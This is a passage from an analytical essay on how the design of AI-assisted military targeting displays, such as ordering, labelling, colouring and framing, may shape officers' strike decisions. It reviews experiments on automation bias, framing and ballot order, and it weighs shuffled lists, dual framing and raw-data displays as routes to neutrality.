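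Overall accuracy figures are little help in choosing a threshold. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, an article based on Bloomberg's reporting, says that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time in tests, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. CSIS reports large improvements in the system since the army's exercises of 2023 and 2024. But a single percentage doesn't separate objects the software missed from objects it misnamed, and a designer who moves the threshold trades one kind of error for the other.

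A designer could replace the label with the probability, which would remove the threshold for applying the label, but the display would still need a threshold for what appears on the screen. A vision model can assign a small probability to a great many patches of an image, and drawing a box around each one would cover the picture.

### Colours and boxes

Maven outlines potential targets in yellow, and friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue, according to the same article. The scheme is easy to learn, but it gives friendly troops and hospitals the same colour, although the reasons for not bombing them differ. It also leaves many things without an outline. Analysts may have examined an unmarked building and found it unimportant, or they may never have looked at it.

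This matters when the records are wrong. Klare cites a preliminary Central Command assessment of the strike on the girls' school in Minab. It found that American intelligence maps did not show that the site, once part of a military base, had long ago become civilian. A map that draws its blue outlines from such records would not have outlined the school, so making the outlines brighter would not have helped.

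Highlighting is easier to give up than selection. A designer could outline every candidate with the same thin grey line or leave the picture unmarked. A tank in open desert would still be easier to see than a launcher under trees, but the designer would not have added to the difference.

Designers also choose when the marks appear. Defense One (2026) reports that commanders who once waited hours for new satellite images now get them within minutes, with target detections. An officer who receives the image and the marks together cannot first assess the image without them. Software could show the unmarked image first, which would add a few seconds. Talbert proposes a similar delay for confidence scores, which analysts would see only after recording their own judgement.

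### Clicks, and what happens without them

Approving a target and rejecting it can take the same number of actions, since a designer could put the two buttons side by side and show the evidence on the same page.

Some recent designs require very few actions from the person approving a target. *Special Report* (Rozouvan, 2026), an article for the defence publisher Janes, describes trials in which a soldier used a phone or tablet to approve targeting information and pass it on. A Palantir representative gave another example, in which the software sends a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer and the pilot confirms the engagement by releasing the missile. The pilot then approves and attacks in a single act, with no moment in between to reconsider. Palantir's head of UK defence told Janes that the military can decide how far to automate targeting, within legal limits.

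A system can also require no action from the operator to approve a shot. In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Cummings notes that the operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. Under such a rule, failing to respond counts as approval, even if the operator is confused or looking at another screen.

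In most recommendation software, by contrast, an entry waits until someone acts on it. This largely leaves the decision open for A, which will be there for two days. But D will be gone in an hour, and if nobody opens its entry by then, the result is the same as a rejection. Every display therefore needs some rule for what happens when the officer does nothing, and for urgent targets that rule can decide the outcome.

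### What no display can avoid

Step 1 is too strong. A targeting display can work without ranking targets, putting verdicts in labels, colouring boxes or making some choices take more clicks than others. Armed forces use these features mostly because they save time. That may be a good reason, but a designer who adopts them has to give it and can't claim that the display needs them.

A weaker version of the step still holds. Any display has to show some things and leave out others, present what it shows in some place or at some moment, mark each entry so that it can be told apart, and set what happens if the officer does nothing. This is enough for the argument to continue, because even a bare display could lead some officers to make different choices than they would with another display.

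The weaker version is a bigger problem for the argument's defenders than the original. Leaving things out is the hardest choice for designers to avoid, and the later steps cover it least well because they concern options the officer can see. Suppose an officer works from the two-row list sorted by probability, sees A and D, and approves A after careful thought. The decision to strike A may well be hers. But she has not decided to strike A rather than C, because C was never on her screen.

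## How much presentation changes what people choose

The officer with the two-row list could not have approved C, whatever she thought of it. A display can also change what an officer thinks of a target she does look at. Either effect is enough to establish step 2 of the argument, that arrangement changes what some officers choose. Researchers have mostly studied the second effect, although the first may well be larger.

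### Being seen and being approved

For a target at any given place in a list,

chance of approval = chance that the officer sees it × chance that the officer approves it once seen.

Suppose officers see the first entry on a list 90 percent of the time and the tenth entry 30 percent of the time, and approve half of what they see. The same target then has a 45 percent chance of approval if listed first and 15 percent if listed tenth, even though its position doesn't affect how officers judge it.

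A different list could produce the same approval rates if officers looked at every entry but took a high ranking as a sign of a good target.

| What position affects | Place | Seen | Approved once seen | Approved overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1 | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Attention | 10 | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Judgment | 1 | 100% | 45% | 45% |
| Judgment | 10 | 100% | 15% | 15% |

Someone who has only a log of approvals can't tell these two lists apart. Doing so would require recording which entries officers opened. It would also require shuffling the list, because in normal use the top entries may get more approvals simply for being better targets.

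The order of a list can change which targets are approved without changing how many, so a headquarters that tracked only the approval rate would miss the effect. If the chance of being seen falls evenly from 90 percent for the first of ten entries to 30 percent for the last, and an officer approves half the entries seen, the officer sees six on average and approves three. Reversing the list leaves those averages unchanged, but the original first target's chance of approval falls from 45 to 15 percent.

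The effect on attention hardly depends on psychology. If an officer has time for 400 targets in a shift and works down a list of 1,000 from the top, reversing the list means she reviews none of the 400 she would otherwise have reviewed, even if she is immune to framing.

Experiments rarely capture this because they usually present one case at a time and require an answer, so every case is seen. None of the main military experiments moved the same target up and down a list, so there are no measurements for targeting officers equivalent to the 90 and 30 percent figures.

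### Advice from a machine and advice from a person

The largest of the military experiments is the study of 2,015 Israeli military personnel mentioned earlier, published in July in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* as *Black Box Warfare* (2026). *Black Box Warfare* reports two experiments that used a rebuilt version of a real Israeli targeting system's interface. The University of Haifa's outline of the project, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes an experimental survey in which participants assess intelligence about a target that comes from either AI or human analysts.

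*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study, which Shereshevsky helped conduct, in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from a machine, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. This reluctance to take a machine's advice is known as algorithm aversion. Many lawyers and ethicists had expected the opposite, automation bias, which is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detailed information.

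A gap like this can close because people become more willing to approve the machine's targets, which would mean more strikes, or because they become warier of the human officers' targets, which would mean fewer. According to the abstract, reproduced on Schneier on Security, explanations also led participants to evaluate the machine's recommendations more thoughtfully, which is compatible with either cause.

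It is also debatable whether this experiment tested framing, because who produced a piece of intelligence is a fact that an officer might reasonably consider. But a person and software often both play a part, as when an analyst at the XVIII Airborne Corps accepts a detection that the software made. A display could truthfully credit either of them, and the Israeli result suggests that the choice would affect how readily officers approved the strike.

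Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. No lives depended on the answers, and people who know that researchers are watching may take more care than usual. The finding also seems to conflict with press reports of officers who approved Lavender's suggestions in about 20 seconds. People may say they distrust a tool when asked in a calm setting, yet still approve its suggestions when there are hundreds of names and a commander who wants targets. However, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite later reporting and think the early accounts of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect.

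### Cadets identifying aircraft

Kahn and colleagues ran an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An adviser then offered an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could keep their first answer or change it. Some cadets read that the adviser was an AI, and others read that it was a human analyst. The description also said that the adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained.

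Cadets changed their answers about equally often for the AI adviser (6.5 percent of the time) and the human one (6.1 percent). The sentence about testing mattered more. They changed 8.5 percent of their answers when told that the adviser was well tested, and 4.6 percent when told that testing was unfinished. The paper's summary table gives a higher overall rate of switching, 14 percent, so the ratio between the rates is probably more reliable than the rates themselves.

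Cadets were randomly assigned one of the two sentences, so the difference between the two rates means that at least 4 in every 100 answers would have been different with the other sentence. The true number could be higher, since some cadets may have reacted in the opposite direction and cancelled out others. The well-tested adviser was no more accurate in this experiment than the untested one, although the cadets could not have known this.

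Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 university-educated civilians of similar age from nine countries. When the AI gave wrong advice on one of the easier pictures, civilians had an estimated 18.2 percent chance of following it, compared with 8.3 percent for cadets, after adjustment for factors such as age and sex. Kahn and colleagues think that military education may explain part of the difference. However, the civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more familiar. The civilians also got only 52 percent of the practice pictures right, about what guessing would produce, while the cadets got 77 percent. Someone who is guessing has little reason to stick to a first answer. The estimates also adjust for practice scores, but the task was so much harder for the civilians that the two groups remain difficult to compare.

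The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, but that figure is probably misleading. Each cadet did five easier rounds, and an AI gave advice in about 44 percent of these, or some 520 rounds in total. The analysis covers 516 rounds, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, although Kahn and colleagues say they excluded those. If it does include them, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer counts as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues do acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

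### Labels on a video

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by an Australian team including Dobos and Boshuijzen-van Burken, tested something closer to the coloured boxes on a Maven screen. In the study, 81 trainee officers operated a simulated remote gun. Each trainee watched 12 clips, about 20 seconds long, of a stranger approaching friendly troops, and decided for each one whether to shoot. The rules allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had correct or incorrect boxes and labels like those vision software produces, and others had none.

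The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether participants chose correctly, but the object the stranger was carrying often made a large difference. In one set of clips, the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera. If the published estimates come from a standard logistic model, participants who saw the sharper footage chose correctly about 93 percent of the time when the object was a rifle, but only about 29 percent of the time when it was a camera, because they usually shot the person carrying it.

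Dobos and colleagues suggest that participants relied on what they saw rather than on the labels. The researchers had also told them that the labels might be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels altogether. With only 81 participants, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a real effect of several percentage points in either direction. In the blurrier version of the rifle-and-camera clips, participants did somewhat worse without labels, but the difference was just short of statistical significance.

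An average effect of zero wouldn't refute step 2, which is about what some officers would have done with a different display. If a label led one officer in ten to shoot who otherwise wouldn't have, and another one in ten to hold fire who otherwise would have shot, the average would stay the same even though the label had changed the decisions of a fifth of the officers. These changes can't be observed directly in an individual officer, because an officer can see a given target for the first time only once.

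How much people can see for themselves may explain some of the disagreement between studies. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) studied people who had to tell enemy combatants from civilians under uncertainty, and concluded that the participants trusted an AI adviser too much. They trusted a robot on a screen as much as one in the room. An officer approving a strike from a list is usually closer to Holbrook's participants than to the Australian gunners, because the officer cannot see what is inside a warehouse.

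### More detail and different words

In *The Devil You Don't Know*, Hood (2023) asked American imagery analysts to count four-door sedans in blurry satellite pictures with help from software. One group saw a single number that the software had supposedly chosen. The other saw a table of results from six models and had to work out which model fitted best. Analysts with the table counted more accurately, with an average error of 3.94 compared with 6.06 for the other group, but they did not follow the software's number any more closely.

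Hood had made up the statistics in the table, so they gave the analysts no more information about the cars. If the improvement was real, it must have come from the format. Of the 75 analysts who started, only 47 finished. In a second experiment, people looking for errors in a text did about as well with the single number as with the table if they could choose between the two formats. But 89 percent of those with a choice finished the task, compared with 45 percent of those without one, so the people who finished in each group may also have differed in patience.

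Hood also studied wording in two online studies, in which software recommended film projects either in words ("likely") or as a number ("75-percent probability"). People whom Hood had led to feel inexpert accepted more of the recommendations when the format changed between the practice round and the real task. The first study's p-value was 0.07, which Hood calls significant although the usual cut-off is 0.05. The second study found a similar pattern. Neither study shows whether "likely" is more persuasive than "75 percent", which the designer of a target list would want to know.

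A 2025 experiment comes closer to testing wording alone in a military setting. Researchers described an invented operation to 274 American undergraduates, either killing a wanted militant or dealing with explosives in a village. Some students read that it had a 50 percent chance of success, and others read the equivalent, that it had a 50 percent chance of failure. Students who read about success rated military action about a third of a standard deviation more desirable. But the wording had no detectable effect on their yes-or-no answers about whether they would take the action.

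Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges and found that they trusted an AI system more when it was described as having a non-lethal purpose, greater precision and some human control. Those officers are much closer than undergraduates to the people who approve strikes. But the survey measured their trust, and an officer can trust a system a little more and still approve the same strikes.

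### The order of the evidence

*Examining the Effect of Information Sequence* (Adelman and Bresnick, 1995) is the clearest demonstration that presentation can change what officers do. Patriot air-defence officers in simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas, received the same information about aircraft in different orders. Under certain conditions, the order changed how the officers identified the aircraft and what action they took against them.

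The experiment grew out of a theory by the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth, which Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues explain in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*. In this theory, people start from their current belief and adjust it with each new fact. The stronger the belief, the more a contrary fact weakens it and the less a supporting fact strengthens it.

An invented example shows how the order of facts can matter. An officer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an aircraft is hostile. Suppose a fact suggesting it is hostile raises her estimate by 40 percent of the gap between that estimate and certainty, and a fact suggesting it is friendly lowers her estimate by 40 percent of its current value. If she learns the hostile fact first, her estimate rises to 70 percent and then drops to 42. If she learns it second, her estimate drops to 30 percent and then rises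 to 58. She ends up thinking the aircraft is probably friendly in the first case and probably hostile in the second. Under the rules of probability, the same two facts should lead her to the same estimate in either order.

The later fact has more influence in this example, but that was not always so with real officers. Adelman reports in *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing* that the earlier information had more influence when officers could explain the later information away, and less when they could not. For example, an officer who already believes that an aircraft is friendly might attribute a missing identification signal to a broken transmitter. The effect appeared both in individual officers and in two-person teams.

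This is good evidence for step 2 because experienced officers given the same facts took different actions. But it concerns the order of facts about one aircraft, not the order of targets in a list. The nearest equivalent on a targeting screen is the order in which the officer reads the model's confidence and the reasons for doubt. Displays and training have also changed a lot since 1995, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current targeting software.

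### Framing after the replication crisis

Much of the psychology behind claims like step 2 comes from a period whose results have not all held up. In the 2010s, researchers who repeated well-known experiments often failed to get the original results. They failed especially often with studies of social priming, in which incidental cues, such as holding a hot coffee or sitting at a dirty desk, had appeared to shift people's judgments about unrelated matters.

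Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, argues that the evidence for framing effects is much stronger than the evidence for priming effects. The classic example of framing is a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease will kill 600 people unless someone acts. One programme saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Most people prefer the certain option. When the same programmes are described in terms of deaths, so that 400 people will certainly die under the first, people tend to prefer the gamble. Knobe, an experimental philosopher, gives no replication figures but judges that research on effects like this one continues to look very solid.

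Knobe also thinks the contrast should change how people understand framing. If priming had been real, judgment would be so unstable that almost anything could change it. Framing may instead show that people have stable intuitions that contradict each other. Someone can feel drawn to both answers to the disease problem at once, even after realising that the two versions are equivalent, much as a visual illusion persists after a person has measured the lines.

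If Knobe is right, telling officers about framing will not by itself remove its effect, although asking them for reasons may still weaken it. The failure of priming research is also a reason to doubt the more extravagant claims about displays. Describing a strike by the people it will save rather than the people it will kill could well change some decisions, but there is much less reason to think that a slightly different shade of grey on the display would.

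### How strong a version of step 2 survives

Read literally, step 2 is the claim that every arrangement changes what some officers choose. No experiment could establish that, and it may well be false for minor visual details. A much safer claim is that some other arrangement of the same facts would lead some officers to decide differently when they have more targets than they have time to review, or when the evidence about a target is mixed. The first case follows from the limit on time, since officers who can't finish a long list will reach different targets if its order changes. The second rests mainly on the Patriot experiments, with some support from framing research on civilians.

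The narrower claim doesn't specify the direction or size of a display's effect on people's choices. The Israeli personnel became less willing to approve a strike when they thought a machine had produced the intelligence, although critics of military AI often assume that displays push people towards approval. The cadets' minimum of 4 answers in 100 comes from one sentence about testing in an aircraft-recognition task, and would be a poor basis for estimating how often officers would reverse an approval because of a sort order.

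This is enough for step 3 if "influence" means exposure to conditions that can sway a decision. But the best support for step 2 comes from targets that officers never see, which the rest of the argument covers least. The hard case for authorship was the officer who examines and approves a target but would have rejected it on a different screen. The Patriot experiments are good evidence that such officers exist, but nobody has measured how common they are among the people now approving strikes.

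## Attempts at a neutral display

A designer could try to build a screen that sways no officer. It would be hard to tell whether this had worked, because there is no choice made without a display to compare an officer's choice with. A more workable aim is a screen whose presentation favours no target and neither verdict. The designer could shuffle the list, state each fact in two opposite ways, report bare probabilities, or remove the machine's suggestions and show the raw data.

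### Shuffling the list

A fair shuffle gives every possible order of the list the same chance each time an officer opens it. This is neutral in treatment, because each target has an equal chance of each place. It can also be neutral in intention, as long as nobody keeps reshuffling until they like the order.

The political theorist Martin Wilkinson thinks that manipulation requires a manipulator, someone who wants to control what another person believes or does. Ivanković and Moles cite him for the view that random layouts leave no person "under anyone else's control". Randomizing the order of a target list prevents a contractor from using that order to get more approvals from officers, but the contractor can still choose which targets go into the list.

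Shuffling does less for neutrality in effect. Suppose first place adds 10 percentage points to a target's chance of approval. With four candidates, each comes first a quarter of the time, so each gains 2.5 points on average. But the officer sees only one screen, where the first candidate gets all 10 extra points and the other three get none. If she approves A because it came first, the order has still influenced her decision, even though C could have come first on a different draw.

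Shuffling a long list can make the officer miss urgent items. If there are 200 items and she has time to read 20, she has a one in ten chance of seeing any given item, however urgent it is. If ten of the 200 are urgent, she sees one of them on average, and about a third of the time she sees none. Sorting by time left would put all ten among the 20 she reads.

Grill says that randomising between designs "seems silly", even though it avoids deliberate nudging. Ivanković and Moles doubt that it always makes sense. They find it hard to imagine a park designed at random, or a doctor who chooses at random how to describe a diagnosis. A target list is easier to randomise than a park, since the software only has to rearrange rows. The software could also pick at random between "detection" and "possible launcher", but two officers discussing the same object might then read different words.

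Their other objection applies more directly to targeting. A designer can leave the order to chance only by giving up the power to veto harmful orders, because using a veto is also a way of choosing. Suppose the designer rejects any order that puts D, which has an hour left, in the bottom half of the list of four. Of the 24 possible orders, 12 remain, and D comes first in six of them, three times as often as any other candidate. Ivanković and Moles ask why someone who has ruled out the harmful arrangements shouldn't also rule out those with no benefit. They concede that randomising can sometimes remove the choice architect, however undesirable the result. Quigley (2014), in *Nudging for Health*, similarly argues that people may have reason to prefer health options that a state has deliberately designed to options that arise at random.

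### Ballots

Elections are the best-known case of authorities deliberately giving up control of an order. California used to list incumbents first. According to MIT Election Lab's *Ballot order effects*, the state's Supreme Court accepted that the top position brings a significant advantage and held that assigning it alphabetically was unconstitutional. Since 1975, officials have drawn the 26 letters at random and listed candidates by the resulting alphabet. In an example from Center for Civic Design's *Ballot Order* (2025), the alphabet begins A, Z, R, C, H, E, W, so Cohen comes first and Williams second.

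The draw gives every candidate a fair chance at the advantage of being listed first, but one candidate still gets it. Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025) measured this advantage in *Alphabet Soup*, using data on more than 29,000 local elections in California. First place added 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to a candidate's share of the vote and about 5 points to the chance of winning. Results from other studies differ on how general the effect is. MIT Election Lab describes a study of California's 1998 general election in which some candidates lost votes by appearing first.

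Among candidates not already in office, first place was also worth more to non-white candidates (1.9 points) than to white ones (1.2 points). Freeder and colleagues suggest that voters may otherwise overlook the non-white candidates. A fair draw therefore helps non-white candidates more on average, even though it gives everyone the same chance of being first. Shuffling a target list could have a similar effect. If first place adds 10 points to the approval of targets with mixed evidence and nothing to clear cases, shuffling four entries adds an average of 2.5 points to each target with mixed evidence and doesn't change the approval of the clear ones.

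Rotation goes further than a single draw by varying the order of names across ballot papers. The politician Neil Robson was instrumental in getting Tasmania to adopt one version in 1979, and the Australian Capital Territory has used it since 1995, according to Elections ACT. Elections ACT's *Ballot Papers for the Legislative Assembly* explains that the territory prints 60 versions of each column of names. In a column of five, each candidate is at the top of one-fifth of the papers.

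Rotation works in an election because thousands of votes are added up. Each candidate is listed first for about the same number of voters, so much of the advantage of the top place cancels out in the total. A strike usually has one approving officer, so there is nothing to add up. An armed force could imitate rotation by showing the same four targets to four officers, each with a different target on top. It would then strike only the targets that three of the four officers approve. At the 72 seconds per decision that the US Army's goal implies, each target would take nearly five minutes of officers' time. The panel would also not correct for features that make all four targets look more suitable for attack.

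Election officials also rotate names on ballots because they must not favour any candidate. That reason doesn't apply to targeting, because a targeting staff is supposed to have a view about which targets matter most.

Changing the order can also cause mistakes. *Ballot Design and Electoral Outcomes* (Arlotto, Belloni and colleagues, 2025) considers voters who assume that the parties appear in the same order in every contest. When the order differs, their votes don't match their intentions. Meredith and Salant list voter confusion and administrative expense as drawbacks of rotating and randomising names. Alaska's rotation allowed two Republicans called Dan Sullivan to appear next to each other in the 2026 Senate race, and the state had to add details to tell them apart. An officer who has spent weeks with the most urgent target at the top could similarly open the entry for the wrong warehouse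 after a shuffle.

Some people rank candidates with little regard to their names. In *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates*, Atsusaka (2024) asked Alaskans to rank the four candidates in each of two real races, twice per race, with the names in random order. A name's position made little difference, but many people seemed to mark the grid in a visual pattern, most often a diagonal line from first choice to fourth. In the House race, 31 percent marked the same pattern both times, as did 37 percent in the Senate race, although no more than 3 percent saw the names in the same order twice. Shuffling the names spreads such votes among the candidates, but the votes still don't reflect anyone's opinion. Similarly, if a tired officer approves whichever target is listed first, shuffling the list would vary the targets approved but wouldn't make the officer examine them any better.

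### Saying it both ways

Another proposal is to state each fact in both directions. An entry would read "80% likely valid, 20% likely a mistake" instead of "80% likely valid". This adds only a few words and is neutral in treatment between the two descriptions. It would also be neutral in effect if the two descriptions influenced the reader equally strongly in opposite directions.

Medical researchers have tested pairs like this because doctors must tell patients their chances of living and dying. Peng, He and colleagues (2013), in *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, gave 404 Chinese medical students a choice between two cancer treatments. Surgery would kill 50 in 100 patients during the operation but leave 40 in 100 alive after five years. Radiotherapy would kill nobody during treatment but leave only 20 in 100 alive after five years. Some students read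 how many patients would live, some how many would die, and some both.

The students answered on a scale from 1, a confident choice of radiotherapy, to 6, a confident choice of surgery. Among those advising a patient, the average was 3.41 with the survival figures, 2.16 with the death figures and 3.03 with both. The average with both was closer to the survival group's, and the difference between those two was not statistically significant. Students who imagined being the patient showed no significant framing effect. An officer approving a strike is closer to the adviser, since other people bear most of the consequences. However, Peng and colleagues contradict themselves on whether the difference between advisers and patients was significant.

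Two other experiments found the same tendency. Peng and colleagues describe one by Armstrong, in which people who saw only mortality curves were less likely to prefer preventive surgery than those who saw survival curves or both. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* (van de Water, van Kleef and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result for a more toxic but more effective treatment, from a 1989 study by O'Connor that it rates as low quality. An officer who reads "80% likely valid, 20% likely a mistake" may therefore choose much as they would if they saw only the 80 percent figure, though nobody seems to have tested this with targets.

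These results don't prove that showing both sets of figures is biased, because nobody knows what the students would have chosen without any wording. The survival figures may have swayed them even when the death figures were included. Or the death figures alone may have frightened them away from a good treatment, and adding the survival figures corrected this. An average exactly halfway between the other two wouldn't have settled the question either.

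van de Water and colleagues also describe an experiment by Chao, in which people considered chemotherapy after seeing its benefit in one of four statistical formats. Those who saw a relative reduction in risk were more likely to favour chemotherapy. Once everyone had seen all four formats, the groups no longer differed in their choices, but people found the combination more confusing than a single format. This suggests that extra formats can undo the effect of the first one. It doesn't show that the combination had no effect of its own, since by then everyone had seen it.

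The European Food Safety Authority tested two wordings with the same numbers as the target entry. Its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes focus groups that considered an 80 percent chance that people's exposure to a substance was within the safe level, and a 20 percent chance that it was above. The first wording left people's sense of the risk fairly stable, while the second made them reconsider, some judging the risk higher and others lower. No group had a majority in favour of combining the two wordings, although experts commonly advise it. The sample was small, but officers might not welcome a longer entry with both figures either.

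Designers must also decide which half comes first. In Peng's experiment, the combined version mentioned the patients who would survive surgery before those who would die from it, and no group read the reverse order. This might explain part of the lean. NICE, which issues guidance to the English health service, advises using pictograms so that people see both framings at once. One attraction of this advice is that a picture can avoid a fixed reading order. A targeting display could show 100 small squares, with 80 in one colour and 20 in another. Designers would still have to choose the colours, and making the 20 red would give a different impression from making the 80 red.

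The two halves of the target entry aren't exact opposites. The opposite of "valid" is "not valid", whereas "mistake" implies that someone has already decided to strike. The pair also leaves out other accurate descriptions. If the probabilities are reliable, an officer who approves 50 targets at 80 percent should expect about 10 of them to be wrong, which may sound more alarming than "20% likely a mistake".

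Few medical publishers follow the advice to use both framings. *Quality Assessment of Official Online Cancer Screening Information Materials in Europe* found that only 6 of 182 documents fully stated outcomes as both gains and losses.

### Reporting only the probability

The designer could instead drop "valid" and "mistake" and show just the number. A debate in the philosophy of science bears on this choice. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. On this view, designers make a value judgment when they set the threshold at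 which their software labels something a valid target.

Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, and can instead report how probable they are and let other people decide what to do. He pointed out that accepting a hypothesis once and for all can't serve everyone who relies on it. A doctor needs to be surer that a polio vaccine is safe before giving it to a child than a vet does before giving it to a monkey.

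Candidate C illustrates Jeffrey's point. Its probability of being a valid target is 0.70, whichever weapon the officer uses. That might be enough to justify using the small bomb, which would probably kill one civilian, but not the large one, which would probably kill four. Showing the probability instead of a single label lets the officer apply a different standard to each decision.

Rudner had anticipated a reply like Jeffrey's. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.70 has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is 0.70, and must have judged the evidence for it strong enough. Defenders of Jeffrey can answer that someone can be 70 percent confident without accepting any further claim about that confidence. This seems right about a person's own beliefs but is less convincing about a number on a screen. Before the software could produce 0.70, people had to decide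 which pictures to train it on, whether a blurry shape in one of them counted as a launcher, and when they had tested the model enough.

The philosopher Heather Douglas made this kind of reply in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Her main example was a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver at different times disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Someone had to classify the borderline slides before anyone could estimate the risk, and calling them all harmless would have made dioxin look safer. Even if a scientist had reported only a probability, that probability would have depended on how the slides were classified.

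Suppose two versions of a targeting model did equally well in tests, but one gives C a probability of 0.62 and the other 0.78. The engineers could show either number, or the average, 0.70. If the officer requires at least 0.75 before striking, their choice determines the outcome. Showing the range is more honest, but the officer then has to decide what to do when her threshold falls inside it, and the engineers have still decided which models were good enough to include.

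Jeffrey's proposal still improves on the label. The remaining judgments are usually smaller and further from the strike, and the officer again decides how sure is sure enough. Numbers also communicate some things better than words. Van de Water and colleagues found two high-quality studies in which people understood the risk of side effects better from percentages or frequencies than from verbal descriptions. But in another study they reviewed, 61 percent of patients correctly interpreted a percentage for the risk of side effects, and only 17 percent did so for the risk of complications.

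Showing only a number for each candidate is neutral in treatment, since every candidate gets the same kind of figure and no verdict. It is not neutral in effect, because it favours A, whose 0.92 is the highest of the four, even if the list is in random order. The officer cannot learn from that figure that a strike on A would probably kill six civilians.

### Showing the raw data

The most radical option is to remove the machine's suggestions and give the officer the images and reports themselves, or an unmarked map. Because the software doesn't rank, label or score anything, the display has a strong claim to neutrality in treatment. It also lets the officer notice things that a model would have filtered out.

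It also takes a lot of time. A square 50 kilometres on each side, photographed at half a metre per pixel, produces an image of 10 billion pixels. A large modern monitor shows about 8 million, so seeing the whole area in full detail takes around 1,200 screens. At ten seconds each, that is more than three hours for one pass over one image. An officer with less time will see only part of the image, and nobody has chosen that part for a good reason. She may also miss a clinic that a marked map would have outlined.

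The altitude readings on the USS Vincennes were raw data, but leaving the crew to interpret them did not make the display neutral between "climbing" and "descending" in any useful sense.

Raw data is also not a fair sample of the world. Suppose a drone watches one district for 20 hours and another for two, and armed men move about equally often in both. The drone will record about ten times as many sightings in the first district. A map that marks every sighting with the same grey dot will make that district look ten times as dangerous. Dividing the sightings by the hours of observation would correct this, but the data would no longer be raw. The officer would also need to know where the drone hadn't flown at all.

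### Where a shuffle is right

Designers can sometimes make a display neutral in intention, by leaving the order of targets to chance, or neutral in treatment, by giving every target the same kind of entry. They can almost never make it neutral in effect. The main exceptions are clear cases, such as a working hospital, where it hardly matters which display the officer has.

Shuffling is still the right choice for true ties. Suppose two warehouses in different villages have the same probability of being valid targets, the same military value, the same time left and the same expected number of civilian deaths. There is then no reason to list either one first. If the software breaks such ties by order of discovery, the village that drones search first will keep appearing at the top of the list, and its people will bear more of the risk for no good reason. The warehouse at the top of a shuffled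 list may still be more likely to be chosen because of its position, but both villages had the same chance of being placed there, as candidates do in California's random draw for ballot order.

Equal scores are not enough to make a true tie. Under the formula used earlier to score the four candidates, B and C tie when the weight on each expected civilian death is 1.44. But a strike on C would probably kill someone and a strike on B would not, so the tie depends on a weight that somebody chose and that the officer may disagree with. Two targets with slightly different scores, such as 0.81 and 0.80, can be tied in practice if the model can't reliably tell such cases apart and nothing else separates them. The software can then shuffle those two entries and leave the rest of the list alone, including any target that will be gone in an hour.

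## Whether framing takes the decision away from the officer

Except in clear cases, then, an officer approves strikes from a screen that could have swayed her. Steps 4 to 6 of the argument are meant to show that the approval can still be hers. They rely on a comparison with briefing a commander and asking for a decision, which armies did long before they had targeting software.

### A commander and her staff

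Suppose a brigade commander has to stop an enemy column from crossing a river. Her staff drafts six plans and drops three as impractical. The operations officer presents the other three, beginning with his favourite, an air strike on the bridge. He calls it "decisive" and another plan "slow", and his map shows the bridge in red. The commander asks who else uses the bridge, listens to the answer and orders the strike.

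In briefing the commander, the operations officer has put the options in order, labelled them, highlighted one and left some out, which is everything that critics complain of in a targeting display. If framing alone took a decision away from the person making it, no commander who acted on a briefing would be the author of her order.

If framing takes the decision away from the commander, it also takes it away from the operations officer, whom a critic might call the real decision-maker. He picked his favourite using reports whose order and wording analysts had chosen, and the analysts relied on summaries from drone crews. The same rule would take the decision away from each of them in turn, leaving it with nobody. The commander couldn't get it back by inspecting the bridge herself, because she would arrive by one road at one time of day and see some things before others.

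Wood (2026) also notes in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that standard procedures and limits on where and when a weapon may fire have long spread control of weapons over many people, yet hardly anyone concludes that nobody controls them. The law of armed conflict assumes the same division of labour, since it judges commanders by the information available to them, most of which comes from other people.

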